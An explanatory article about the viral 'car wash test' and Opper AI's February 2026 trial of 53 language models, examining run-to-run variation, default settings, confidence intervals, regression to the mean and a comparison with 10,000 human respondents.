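# The car wash test: Opper AI's February 2026 trial of 53 language models

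## The question and where it came from

The car wash test is a question that people began asking AI chatbots in early 2026: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. People asked the question to see whether chatbots would notice this obvious requirement. Felix Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that when the company Opper AI tried the question on 53 language models, the programs behind such chatbots, 42 answered "walk" on the first attempt.

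Answering correctly takes one step of reasoning. Walking would leave the car at home, so the person has to drive. The distance is irrelevant, but it is the only number in the question, and a short distance is usually a good reason to walk. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the short distance a cue, meaning a conspicuous detail that suggests an answer. It calls the car's presence at the car wash a hidden constraint, meaning an unstated condition that any working plan must meet. Both terms also apply to many other everyday problems. The question also doesn't say where the car is now. Most people assume it is with the speaker, though some critics think the wording leaves real room for doubt.

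### Language models, prompts and runs

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It answers a written request, called a prompt, by building up text in small steps. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, adds one of these pieces to the answer, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

A model often processes more than the user's prompt, and the additional text can change its answer. Whoever runs the model can put a standing instruction, called the system prompt, before the user's prompt, and chatbot users normally never see it. Some chatbots also add notes about the user from earlier conversations. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, came to the car wash question through InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program with a long system prompt. InterviewMate answered "drive", while every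 model that Jo tried on its own answered "walk". One user reported the opposite effect in the comments on felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, the post that brought Opper's results to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The user said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 recommended walking when the app supplied it with stored memories and biographical details, and driving once both were turned off.

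Neither story proves much on its own, because the same model can give different answers to the same text. A run is one call to a model with a prompt, which returns one answer. On each run, the software usually draws each piece of text at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives, instead of always taking the most likely piece. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature *T*, the ratio between the probabilities of two candidate pieces is the model's original ratio raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model, at the point that decides its answer, gives "walk" a probability of 70 per cent and "drive" 30 per cent. At temperature 1, it will answer "drive" in about three runs out of ten. At temperature 0.5, the ratio of 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, and it will answer "drive" in about 16 per cent of runs. At temperature 0, the software always takes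 the most likely piece, so the model never answers "drive".

Jo chose a temperature of 0.7 in order to compare several prompts. At zero, twenty runs of a prompt would have given nearly identical results, and a prompt that made the right answer somewhat more likely could have looked useless. Random choices early in an answer also affect the rest, because the model computes each new piece from everything already written. For example, an answer that opens by remarking how short 50 metres is becomes more likely to conclude "walk".

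In Opper's *1x run results*, the entry for a single run of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, contains the answer "walk", a time of 2.72 seconds and a few sentences of justification. The justification is that walking is practical, is good for the environment and will allow the user to "easily transport your car to the wash", although a user who walked would leave the car behind.

Repeated runs can vary in wording without changing the answer. In Opper's *10x run results*, one model answered "walk" all ten times, though its reasons shifted between saved fuel, convenience and the nuisance of parking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer between runs. Wunderlich quotes one run in which it wrote that the car needs to be at the car wash, and another in which it considered only how quickly a person can walk 50 metres. A single run can't show how often such a model answers correctly.

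Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. The answer then depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt, so a line about where the car must be can affect the answer, but reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct one. In the first big discussion of the question on Hacker News, one user reported that two of Anthropic's Claude models recommended driving at a medium level of reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended walking even at a high one. GPT-5.2 switched to driving when the user added that the car was at home. One of the two Claude models was Opus 4.5, which never answered "drive" in Wunderlich's ten runs at default settings. The extra reasoning may explain the difference, but one anonymous report isn't enough to show that it does.

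### From a Mastodon post to a test suite

The question became widely known through a post on the social network Mastodon, which Li and colleagues date to 15 February 2026. Its author, who goes by Kévin (@knowmadd), had put the question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. These were consumer products, and he did not control their system prompts or settings. Their four answers showed that the failure can happen but gave very little indication of how common it is.

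The question spread from Mastodon to Hacker News, where the thread had 1,499 points (readers' votes) and 943 comments by Jo's count. Jo picks out three themes in the discussion. Many commenters held that language models cannot infer the prerequisites that people take for granted. One said that nobody asking a friend this question would first explain that the car runs, the tank is full and the keys are to hand. Others brought up the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In its original form, a program that plans by logic must work out which facts an action leaves unchanged, and has no principled way of knowing which unstated facts are relevant. The car wash question resembles only the second of these difficulties. The third theme was whether models can learn to cope with ordinary loose speech or people will have to write to them in a more exact language. Several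 commenters pointed out that programmers already use exact languages to instruct computers.

The question was also spreading outside technical circles. An anonymous commenter in *Culture War Roundup for the week of February 16, 2026*, a thread on the discussion forum The Motte, wrote that it had gone viral on TikTok the night before and was all over Hacker News that morning. The comment is weak evidence for the exact order of events, but it fits the date of the Mastodon post.

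People changed the question as they passed it on. *The Viral 'Car Wash Test' is Exposing a Hilarious Blind Spot*, on the motoring site MotorBiscuit, puts the car wash 40 metres from home and mentions that the distance varied between users. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* puts it at 100 feet, about 30 metres. By July, researchers had named a paper after the question. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 50 metres but has the speaker want to "get my car washed".

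That last change may matter. The MotorBiscuit writer first asked ChatGPT about wanting to wash the car, and it recommended walking. When the writer asked again about wanting to get the car washed, it recommended driving. The writer concluded that the first wording had been unclear about who would do the washing. That is a reasonable guess, but Wu and colleagues show Gemini and DeepSeek recommending walking in reply to the supposedly clearer wording, so the rewording does not reliably fix the error. The writer also tried each version only once, so the different answers may have come from variation between runs.

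It is less certain that Kévin invented the question than that he made it famous. Jo names his post as the origin, Li and colleagues call it the original post, and no dated copy from before 15 February has been found. Wunderlich writes only that the question had been circulating online. However, a Hacker News user commenting on Opper's results recalled trying the question on Claude Opus 4.6 the day it was released, which was in early February. If the memory is accurate, the question was circulating a week or more before the Mastodon post. But nothing else supports it, and people often misremember dates by more than that.

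Ryan Allen then published a test suite on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that others could rerun to measure how often different models fail the question. According to Jo, who used the suite as a starting point, most leading models failed Allen's test at the first attempt. Allen's version puts the car wash 100 metres away instead of 50, and Jo kept that distance, so two slightly different questions now have the same name.

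Jo suspects that the longer distance makes driving a little more natural and the question a little easier. It made no visible difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got none of Jo's 20 runs right at 100 metres with the bare question, and none of Wunderlich's ten at 50. The agreement is useful because the two worked separately and with different settings. But a small effect of distance could still change the scores of models that answer correctly only some of the time.

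### Opper AI and the date of its report

Opper AI is a startup that sells software to businesses that build products on language models. Its gateway gives customers a single point of access to models from many providers, and its AI Control Plane records each call for the customer to inspect later. Wunderlich used both for the test, which let the small company question 53 models from competing developers in the same way. Opper also sells "context features", which add selected examples and background to a request. After the test, it built AI Roundtable, where more than 200 models answer and debate a question that a visitor submits.

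The report carries Wunderlich's name. The Hacker News user felix089, evidently the same person, presented the test as his own work and called Opper "my startup". He therefore had a commercial interest in the outcome, which is evident in the report. In its last part, he argues that businesses can make models more reliable by giving them better context, and cites a separate experiment in which a small model with Opper's context features matched the output of a leading one at 98.6 per cent lower cost. A Hacker News commenter soon pointed out that Wunderlich had not repeated the car wash question with added context, so the test provides no evidence for this claim.

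Opper released the data from every run, including each model's reasoning, so anyone can check that 42 of the first 53 answers were "walk". Its commercial interest matters less for that count than for the conclusion it draws from a riddle about a car about the reliability of business software, because that conclusion supports the case for its products.

The report's page shows an update from April 2026 but no publication date. Li and colleagues date the report to 19 February 2026, four days after the Mastodon post. The later date of 23 February is that of felix089's post, based on comment times in a copy of the thread from Hacker News (2026), which fall on that evening in UTC. By then the work already included the single run, the ten repeated runs and a comparison with 10,000 people. Jo's paper is dated 25 February, and Jo added its last set of trials about six days after the others, so the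 first of Jo's experiments must have taken place by about 19 February, around the day Opper published.

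## How Opper put the question to 53 models

Wunderlich sent the same question once to each of the 53 models through Opper's gateway. He used no system prompt and kept each provider's default settings. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its choice in a reasoning field.

A program that calls a model through the gateway can attach a schema, a machine-readable description of the form the answer must take. A schema can limit part of the answer to a fixed list of options. According to Opper's documentation, the gateway checks each answer against the schema and returns an error if they do not match. A reply of "it depends" would therefore have caused a failed call. The data contain no sign of such a failure, and every recorded answer is one of the two permitted words.

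The schema also casts some doubt on the statement that there was no system prompt. Models can't follow a format they have no information about, so each one was probably given a description of the format along with the question. *Introduction to Schema Based Prompting*, an article by Sandahl on Opper's blog, gives an example in which the schema and a short instruction go into the system prompt and only the data go into the user's prompt. If the car wash calls worked the same way, every model had a system prompt, although it may have contained little besides the answer format. Wunderlich doesn't address this. At least one model did receive a description of the format, since Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity, remarked in its explanation that "the schema forces 'drive' or 'walk'". The models were therefore filling in a form, which is slightly different from replying to someone in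 a chat.

### Whether the reasoning came before the choice

The order of the fields in a schema can determine whether a model writes its reasoning before or after its answer. The software company Weaviate, for example, says in its documentation that placing a reasoning field before the answer field makes the model write its reasoning first. Earlier text affects what a model writes next, so a sentence about where the car must be could have led the model to "drive" if the reasoning field came first. If the choice came first, the explanation could only justify a decision already made.

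The published data do not show whether Opper's schema put the answer or the reasoning first. Each record in the single-run file lists the answer above the reasoning, but Opper's software assembled these records after the calls, adding whether the answer was correct and how many seconds the call took. In the ten-run file, the software put all of a model's answers in one list and all of its explanations in another. Neither file includes the schema.

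The wording of the explanations is also a poor guide to whether a model chose before or after explaining. One explanation by GPT-5 mini ends with "Therefore walk", as if the choice were still to come. In the single run, Sonar Pro wrote at length that walking is cleaner but then concluded in favor of driving, as it might if it had already written "drive". But a model can write a conclusion after it has chosen, and it can also change its position partway through an explanation. Models in thinking mode had also produced separate reasoning before they filled in either field. The explanations are therefore better evidence of how the models justified their answers than of how they arrived at them.

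### The result of the single run

The table shows, by developer, which 11 models answered "drive".

| Developer | Answered "drive" | Models that answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 of 9 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI | 1 of 12 | GPT-5 |
| Google | 3 of 8 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro |
| xAI | 2 of 4 | Grok-4, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| Perplexity | 2 of 3 | Sonar, Sonar Pro |
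| Meta (Llama) | 0 of 4 | none |
| Mistral | 0 of 3 | none |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 2 | none |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 1 of 4 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 1 of 3 | GLM-5 |
| MiniMax | 0 of 1 | none |

The single-run file has only 52 records, 42 with "walk" and ten with "drive". The missing model is Claude Opus 4.6, so the only source for its correct answer in the table is Wunderlich's report. There is little reason to doubt that report, since the model answered "drive" in all ten of its later runs.

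Some newer models did worse than older ones. Google's small and fairly old Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite passed, while the larger and more recent Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 passed, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed. Each model answered only once, so some of these differences are bound to be luck, and several did not recur when Wunderlich ran the models again.

### What the models wrote

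All 42 explanations for "walk" mention the short distance. Two thirds also say that walking saves fuel or is better for the environment, and seven mention health or exercise. GPT-4o mini argued only that, at 50 metres, "it is more practical and environmentally friendly to walk rather than to drive". Other models added the trouble of starting the engine and finding somewhere to park. Wunderlich calls this "Correct reasoning about the wrong problem". That is fair, since nearly all of these points would be good advice for someone going to a café.

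DeepSeek v3.2 recommended walking, noting that the question mentioned no bad weather or physical limitations. Its answer addressed possible obstacles to walking but not the need to bring the car.

Some of the failed answers came much closer to recognizing that the car has to be at the wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into an automatic wash, which is the reason to drive. It then dismissed this because "even then you could walk to the facility first", and chose "walk". Claude Opus 4 argued for walking because the user would have to walk back anyway after dropping off the car. Of the eight Anthropic models that failed, six mentioned taking the car to the wash or having it washed there, and still advised the user to go on foot. These models don't seem to have lacked information about the car's role, since they stated the relevant fact but did not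 use it to choose between the options.

In one of the ten later runs, Claude Opus 4.5 described walking the 50 metres and "then driving your car through the wash" as sensible. This plan cannot work as written, because the car would have to be at the car wash already or the user would have to go home to fetch it. In two other runs, the model suggested walking there first to check the queue or pay, then going back for the car. Mistral Medium once suggested that the car might be easier to position "if you walk it into place".

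The correct explanations are mostly short. GPT-5 stated in one sentence that the car has to be at the car wash. Seven of the ten "drive" records in the single-run file make this point plainly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite makes it only in passing, calling driving "more convenient" partly because the user would need to transport cleaning supplies "and the car itself".

The other two come from Perplexity's Sonar models, which search the web before they answer. Their searches found an argument that walking can pollute more than driving, because a walker burns calories and producing the food to replace them takes energy. Wunderlich reports that both models chose "drive" for this reason and calls it "Right answer, insane reasoning". But in the records of the single run, both models cited the argument and also wrote that it hardly matters over 50 metres. Sonar then chose driving because it is convenient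 and "avoids leaving the car unattended". Sonar Pro wrote that "the environmental edge favors walking" but still chose driving, referring vaguely to "nuanced analyses".

The food argument appears in full in the ten-run file, where Sonar Pro wrote that driving 50 metres is "more environmentally efficient than walking". Its figures are inconsistent. It assumed that walking a mile burns 200 calories, which comes to about 6 calories for 50 metres, but it gave 10 to 20 for the trip. Wunderlich adds that Sonar Pro never chose "drive" because the car needs to be there. This is nearly right, but one of its explanations ends with the remark that "walking leaves you without the car at the wash".

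### Default settings and thinking mode

Wunderlich had a practical reason to keep the default settings, because no single group of settings would have worked for all 53 models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a guide for programmers, a request that sets the temperature of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano returns an error. A business that connects to a model and changes nothing also gets the defaults. But developers choose different defaults, including whether the model thinks before it answers.

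This probably affected OpenAI's results. According to Microsoft's documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning unless the programmer asks for it, while earlier reasoning models default to a medium amount. OpenAI also lists "none" as the default for GPT-5.2, and recommends that programmers who keep this setting encourage the model to think or outline its steps before answering. Wunderlich's prompt included no such instruction, though the reasoning field may have had a similar effect if the model filled it in first.

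So GPT-5 very likely answered with thinking mode on, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with it off. The response times weakly support this, though they also depend on model size and server load. GPT-5 took 5.65 seconds to return a choice and a 16-word explanation, whereas GPT-5.1 took 1.87 seconds to return an explanation more than twice as long. A change in a default setting, rather than a decline in ability, may therefore explain why OpenAI's models did worse on this kind of question after GPT-5.

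Similarly, the reasoning version of xAI's Grok-4-1 passed and the non-reasoning version failed. But reasoning did not guarantee a pass. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano have the same default reasoning effort as GPT-5, medium, and both answered "walk", as did Kimi K2 Thinking and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro.

On the day of the post, one Hacker News user called the test rigged because it used models without thinking. felix089 replied, "These are reasoning / thinking models". That is true of some models on the list but misleading for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at their default settings. Another commenter on felix089's post reported asking GPT-5.2 the question ten times with thinking enabled and getting ten correct answers. This conflicts with an earlier Hacker News report that GPT-5.2 recommended walking even at a high level of reasoning. Neither user gave enough detail to explain the disagreement.

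The defaults also limit what chatbot users can learn from the test. OpenAI offers programmers a separate model, gpt-5.2-chat-latest, to match ChatGPT's behaviour. Opper's list has only the plain GPT-5.2, so that model's answer, "walk", is not necessarily what a ChatGPT user would have seen that week.

### What two options leave out

The forced choice made the answers easy to count, since nobody had to judge whether a long, hedged reply amounted to "walk" or "drive". It also prevented models from asking where the car was. One commenter on felix089's post considered such a question the only intelligent reply. felix089 answered that anyone forced to choose should still pick "drive". This is a reasonable defence of the scoring, but it doesn't show how many of the 42 models would have asked for more information if the format had allowed it.

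The format also hid differences between wrong answers. In one of its ten later runs, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that the user would need to drive the car there for the wash, but that "for the initial trip to assess or pay, walking makes sense". A person who read that reply in a chat would probably still get the car washed, after an unnecessary walk. Opper scored it the same as an answer that never mentions moving the car. Opper's scoring also ignored the reasons given for a correct choice, so Sonar's remark about an unattended car counted the same as GPT-5's explanation.

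### Which models made up the 53

Opper's list of 53 models includes two pairs of near-duplicates. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears under its own name and again with the ending "-eu", which presumably marks a version running on European servers. Kimi K2 Thinking also has a separate "Turbo" entry. Counting each pair once changes the failure rate only slightly, from 42 of 53 models (79 per cent) to 40 of 51 (78 per cent).

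The balance between developers matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 21 of the 53 entries but only two of the correct answers, while the other 32 entries include nine correct ones. A list with fewer Claude and GPT models could easily have produced a higher pass rate. Wunderlich's title refers to "leading AI models", but the list also includes older and smaller ones, such as GPT-4.1 nano and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and each counts as much as Claude Opus 4.6. At least one recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was absent, as felix089 confirmed when a commenter asked about it.

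## What ten runs per model added

After the single run, Wunderlich asked each of the 53 models the same question ten more times, which made 530 calls. Opper later explained on its website that it added these runs because people who tried the question themselves kept getting different results.

Five models answered "drive" in all ten runs, 15 did so in some runs, and 33 never did. The counts in the table come from Opper's data file and match the scores in the report for every model.

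| Correct runs out of 10 | Models | Correct runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 50 |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning | 16 |
| 7 | GPT-5 | 7 |
| 6 | GLM-4.7 | 6 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro | 12 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (EU), Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax M2.1 | 6 |
| 1 | DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 4 |
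| 0 | The other 33 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 106 correct runs out of 530, or 20.0 per cent.

### The models that moved

Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" in the single run and "walk" in all ten repeats. In each repeat, it raised the argument about the energy needed to grow food but dismissed it for such a short trip, so "walk" followed naturally from its reasoning. But Wunderlich describes the change as "Same reasoning, opposite answer," writing that Sonar kept producing the same essay about food energy and only flipped the conclusion.

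Kimi K2.5 answered correctly in the single run but in only five of the ten later runs. All five explanations for "drive" included the fact that the car has to get to the car wash, while the five for "walk" were mostly about time, fuel and parking. Only one of the "walk" explanations mentioned washing the car, and its argument was that the user would have to get out at the other end anyway.

GLM-4.7 went the other way, failing the single run but answering correctly in six of the ten repeats. Wunderlich attributes the first failure to bad luck, but a model that is right 60 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of failing any single run. Ten of the 42 models that failed the single run answered "drive" at least once in the repeats, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.7 Flash with four correct runs each, although Wunderlich presents GLM-4.7 as the only model that improved. It was the only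 one of the ten to answer correctly in most of its runs.

These changes also alter the ranking of developers. Perplexity had the best pass rate in the single run, with two of its three models correct, but only 4 of its 30 later runs were correct. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, rose from one correct model in three to 18 correct runs in 30, the highest rate of any developer.

### Whether the results got worse

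The rate of correct answers hardly changed, from 20.8 per cent (11 out of 53) in the single run to 20.0 per cent in the repeats. Wunderlich introduces the ten-run scores with "The results got worse", noting that only five of the 11 models that passed the single run were right all ten times. But passing ten times in a row is harder than passing once, so an inconsistent model is less likely to pass.

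The ten-run scores predict the single-run result well. If each model's score is its true pass rate, the expected number of passes in a single run is the sum of those rates, 10.6. The actual number was 11, well within the variation of about 1.6 passes that chance would typically cause.

Opper's file also scores each model by its most common answer across the ten runs. It marks nine models correct and records Kimi K2.5 as a tie. Nine is two fewer than the 11 correct in the single-run test, a difference that could be due to chance.

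The apparent decline comes from following only the models that had passed. Those 11 were right in 82 of their 110 later runs, or 75 per cent, down from 100. The 42 that had failed were right in 24 of 420, or 6 per cent, up from zero. In an average round of one run per model, the first group gave 2.8 fewer correct answers than in the first round and the second gave 2.4 more, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. This is regression to the mean. A group chosen for its good results includes some members that were lucky, and their luck doesn't carry over to the next trial.

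Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues found the same pattern in much longer tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026). They gave AI agents (models that carry out work in many steps) professional assignments, then reran each assignment five times. Assignments with a recorded pass tended to score lower when repeated and those with a recorded failure tended to score higher, while the average over all assignments barely changed.

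A model that had passed the single run was about 13 times as likely to answer correctly on a later run as one that had failed. But the single run could not distinguish the five consistently correct models from the six others that had also passed.

### What ten runs can establish

A score out of ten only estimates a model's true rate, the share of correct answers it would give over a very large number of runs. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how rough the estimate is. It is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100.

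The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval takes the observed rate *p* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using it on small samples, partly because it gives an interval of zero width when *p* is 0 or 1. For the 38 of Opper's 53 models that scored either zero or ten, the formula would therefore show no uncertainty after only ten runs.

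An exact method avoids this. A model that answers "drive" at a true rate of *p* will answer "walk" ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. At a rate of 31 per cent, that probability is about 2.5 per cent, the chance of error the method allows on each side. A score of 0 out of 10 is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to about 31 per cent, and 10 out of 10 with any rate from about 69 to 100 per cent. For GPT-5's 7 out of 10, the interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. That is too wide to support Wunderlich's remark, based on the 71.5 per cent of people who answered "drive", that GPT-5 is about as reliable as the average person.

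Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary and prefer a method devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson. With Wilson's method, the upper limit for a score of zero is 28 per cent instead of 31, the lower limit for a score of ten is 72 per cent, and GPT-5's interval runs from 40 to 89 per cent. The choice of method makes little difference to what can be concluded from ten runs.

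Two near-identical entries on Opper's list show how much luck can still affect a score out of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored four, and its near-duplicate with the "-eu" ending scored two. If both have a true rate of 30 per cent, their scores will differ by two or more nearly half the time, so neither this difference nor similar ones between other models are meaningful.

More runs narrow the range, but slowly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's study, tested a prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 20 correct answers out of 20, which puts the bottom of the range at 83 per cent. The researchers then ran the prompt 100 times and every answer was correct, which raises the bottom to 96 per cent. By this method, a tester needs 72 runs without a failure to show that a model is right at least 95 per cent of the time.

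These calculations use only the answers, but the explanations sometimes contain more information. Mistral Large gave the same explanation, word for word, in all ten runs. Wunderlich reports that he used no cache, so Opper should not have been returning a stored reply. More likely, Mistral's default settings allow very little randomness. In that case, an eleventh run would almost certainly have produced "walk" as well, and the upper limit of 31 per cent is much too high. But ten identical answers reveal little about how the model would respond if the question were worded slightly differently.

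### Opper's three tiers

Wunderlich sorts the models into five that always get the question right, 15 that sometimes do and 33 that never do. This accurately describes the ten runs, but the data can't support these divisions between the models themselves.

A model with a true rate of 90 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten runs right, which would put it in the "always" group. Otherwise it almost certainly lands in the middle group. GPT-5, which failed three times, may therefore be no worse than Grok-4, which never failed. If the two were equally good and had three failures between them in 20 runs, all three would fall on the same model about 21 per cent of the time. The boundary at the bottom is equally uncertain, since a model with a true rate of 10 per cent also has a 35 per cent chance of scoring zero. Ten runs do separate the top group from the bottom one, because the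 lowest plausible true rate for a model in the top group, 69 per cent, is well above the highest for one in the bottom group, 31 per cent.

Wunderlich writes that the 33 models that scored zero have learned to associate short distances with walking and that "the correct answer isn't accessible to them." But Sonar, one of the 33, gave the correct answer in his single-run test, though not for a good reason.

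Most of the 33 models probably do have very low success rates. Only one of them passed the single run, which is a separate check because Wunderlich did not use it to form the group. That suggests an average success rate of around 3 per cent, though with so few runs it could be as high as 16 per cent. A few of the 33 may well be right about one time in ten, as the four models that scored 1 out of 10 appear to be.

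Li and colleagues measured the preference directly for seven models by comparing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive", which can reveal differences that ten runs would not show. They report log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is positive when "walk" is more likely. Six models had positive averages, ranging from 2.2 to 13.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at 2.2 would answer "drive" about one time in ten and a model at 13.8 about one time in a million, so both could easily score zero out of ten.

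The seventh was GPT-OSS 120B, which was right only once in Opper's ten runs. Li and colleagues found that it favoured "drive" in all six of their wordings, by an average margin equivalent to a probability of about 92 per cent. The two results don't contradict each other, because Li and colleagues put the car wash at 100 metres and did not ask for an explanation in Opper's format. Together they show that a low score can be due to the version of the test rather than the model.

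Even a true rate of zero would not mean that the correct answer was inaccessible to a model. The best example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also gave Jo no correct answers in 20 runs of the bare question. Pooling those runs with Opper's ten, despite the different distance and settings, lowers the upper limit on its true rate to about 12 per cent. But it was right in 17 of 20 runs when Jo's prompt made it state the task before answering. Claude Opus 4.1, another of the 33, wrote in half of its explanations that the user would need to drive the car to the wash. "Did not choose the correct answer under these conditions" would be a fairer description than "not accessible".

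### Passing a test once

Wunderlich calls the middle group the most dangerous for businesses, because a model can pass a trial and then fail in use. A riddle about a car may not predict errors in business software, but for any task, a single success doesn't show that a model is reliable. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing AI agents in simulations, calls it a common mistake to declare an agent ready after it succeeds at a task once.

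Eleven models passed Opper's single run, but six of them later gave at least one wrong answer. GLM-5, a typical case, passed the single run and got eight of the ten repeats right, but recommended walking in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll with one vote per model. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time will be wrong in one such poll out of five on average, even if the model hasn't changed.

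The risk depends on how often people use the model. *AgentWorld* gives an agent that succeeded in eight of ten trials a 2.2 per cent chance of eight successes in a row. This is the chance that eight trials picked at random from those ten were all successes. If the agent's true success rate is exactly 80 per cent, the chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Either way, an agent with a score that sounds good is unlikely to complete a long series without errors.

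For this reason, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends reporting, in addition to an average, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts and the share that it solves every time. By the same measures, 38 per cent of Opper's models were right at least once in ten runs and 9 per cent were right every time, while the average was 20 per cent. The paper also reports that setting a model's temperature to 0 to reduce randomness does not make repeated runs identical in practice, partly because of rounding and the way servers process requests together.

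A model can be consistent without being right, however. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of outcome as a separate quality, which an agent has if it always succeeds or always fails at a given task. By that standard, the 33 models that were wrong in all ten runs were as consistent as the five that were right in all ten. Consistent failure is also easier to catch, since a model that is always wrong will fail on the first run. But a tester needs 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error from a model that is wrong a fifth of the time.

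## How 10,000 people answered, and whether the question is ambiguous

Many people who saw the car wash question online objected that humans would fail it too. Wunderlich had no data on this, so he asked Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgements from large numbers of people, to put the question to 10,000 of them. They had the same two options as the models and no extra context. Of the 10,000, 71.5 per cent chose "drive" and about 2,850 people chose "walk". Wunderlich writes that he had expected far more people to choose "drive". Rapidata, commenting on felix089's post, said it was surprised too and called the question a trick question.

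With 10,000 answers, chance alone would move the result by less than one percentage point either way. The bigger uncertainties are who the respondents were and how carefully they read the question.

### How Rapidata found its respondents

Rapidata reaches people inside other companies' apps. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* gives the language app Duolingo and the game Candy Crush as examples. Instead of watching an advertisement, users can spend a few seconds on a task. Rapidata's founder, Jason Corkill, told VentureBeat that between 50 and 60 per cent choose the task.

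Rapidata does not pay these people. *Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026), which Rapidata published, argues that this gives them less reason to game the system. Being unpaid also gives them little reason to think hard, since they are mostly waiting to get back to their app.

One commenter on felix089's post complained, probably wrongly, that nothing had screened out people who just pick the first answer. According to Teikari, Rapidata starts new respondents on questions whose answers it already knows, mixes more of these into later tasks, and keeps a running reliability score for each person. Rapidata wrote on Hacker News that the 10,000 did not include people who fell below its thresholds. The commenter also complained that the models had to explain their choices and the people did not. This is harder to answer, because without explanations we can't tell a considered "walk" from a careless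 one.

Teikari's comparison gives a rough idea of how many careless answers to expect. Rapidata asked its own crowd and paid participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies, 300 two-option picture questions. On Rapidata, 91.6 per cent of individual answers were right, compared with 98.0 per cent on Prolific. If all of Rapidata's errors came from people pressing a button at random, about 17 per cent of its answers were random, because half of such guesses would be right. The same share of random answers to the car wash question would account for 8.4 of the 28.5 percentage points for "walk". Among everyone else, about 76 per cent would still have chosen "drive".

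Random answering therefore probably explains less than a third of the "walk" responses. But careless people don't always answer at random. Someone who takes in only "50 meters" and "walk or drive" will tend to choose "walk", and picture questions can't measure how many people did that.

Wunderlich describes the respondents as having "two buttons and no time to think". Rapidata has at least sometimes discouraged very fast answers. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) describes an image-rating study by two Rapidata employees in which anyone who answered faster than a set minimum had to wait five seconds before continuing. Wunderlich does not say whether the car wash question had such a penalty.

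### Country and language

Rapidata says it can reach people in more than 190 countries. According to its documentation, clients can restrict an order by country, language, age or reliability score, but Wunderlich mentions no such restriction. The 10,000 were therefore probably an international group. The 144,292 participants in Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's study came from 145 countries. Compared with the world's population, they included too many Africans and too few North Americans. A relatively large share were young.

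This matters because people don't use car washes the same way everywhere. One Hacker News commenter remembered a small city where customers walked to the car wash with their keys, told the staff where the car was parked and came back for it later. "Walk" is a good answer for someone used to that arrangement. Other respondents may never have used a car wash.

It is also unclear which language people read the question in. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen write that their tasks appeared in the language of each person's phone. But Rapidata's translation setting does not translate text that a client submits as data, according to *Translation behaviour*, its page for programmers. If Opper submitted the question as data, some people may have had to answer it in English without knowing the language well. If Opper submitted it as an instruction, Rapidata may have translated it, and small changes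 in wording could have made it easier or harder.

### Comparing the people with the models

Wunderlich writes that 71.5 per cent is "a higher success rate than 48 out of 53 models tested". His own scores give 46, since seven models scored higher in their ten runs. In his next sentence, he names those seven as the only models that outperform the average human. The figure of 48 probably comes from subtracting only the five perfect scorers from 53.

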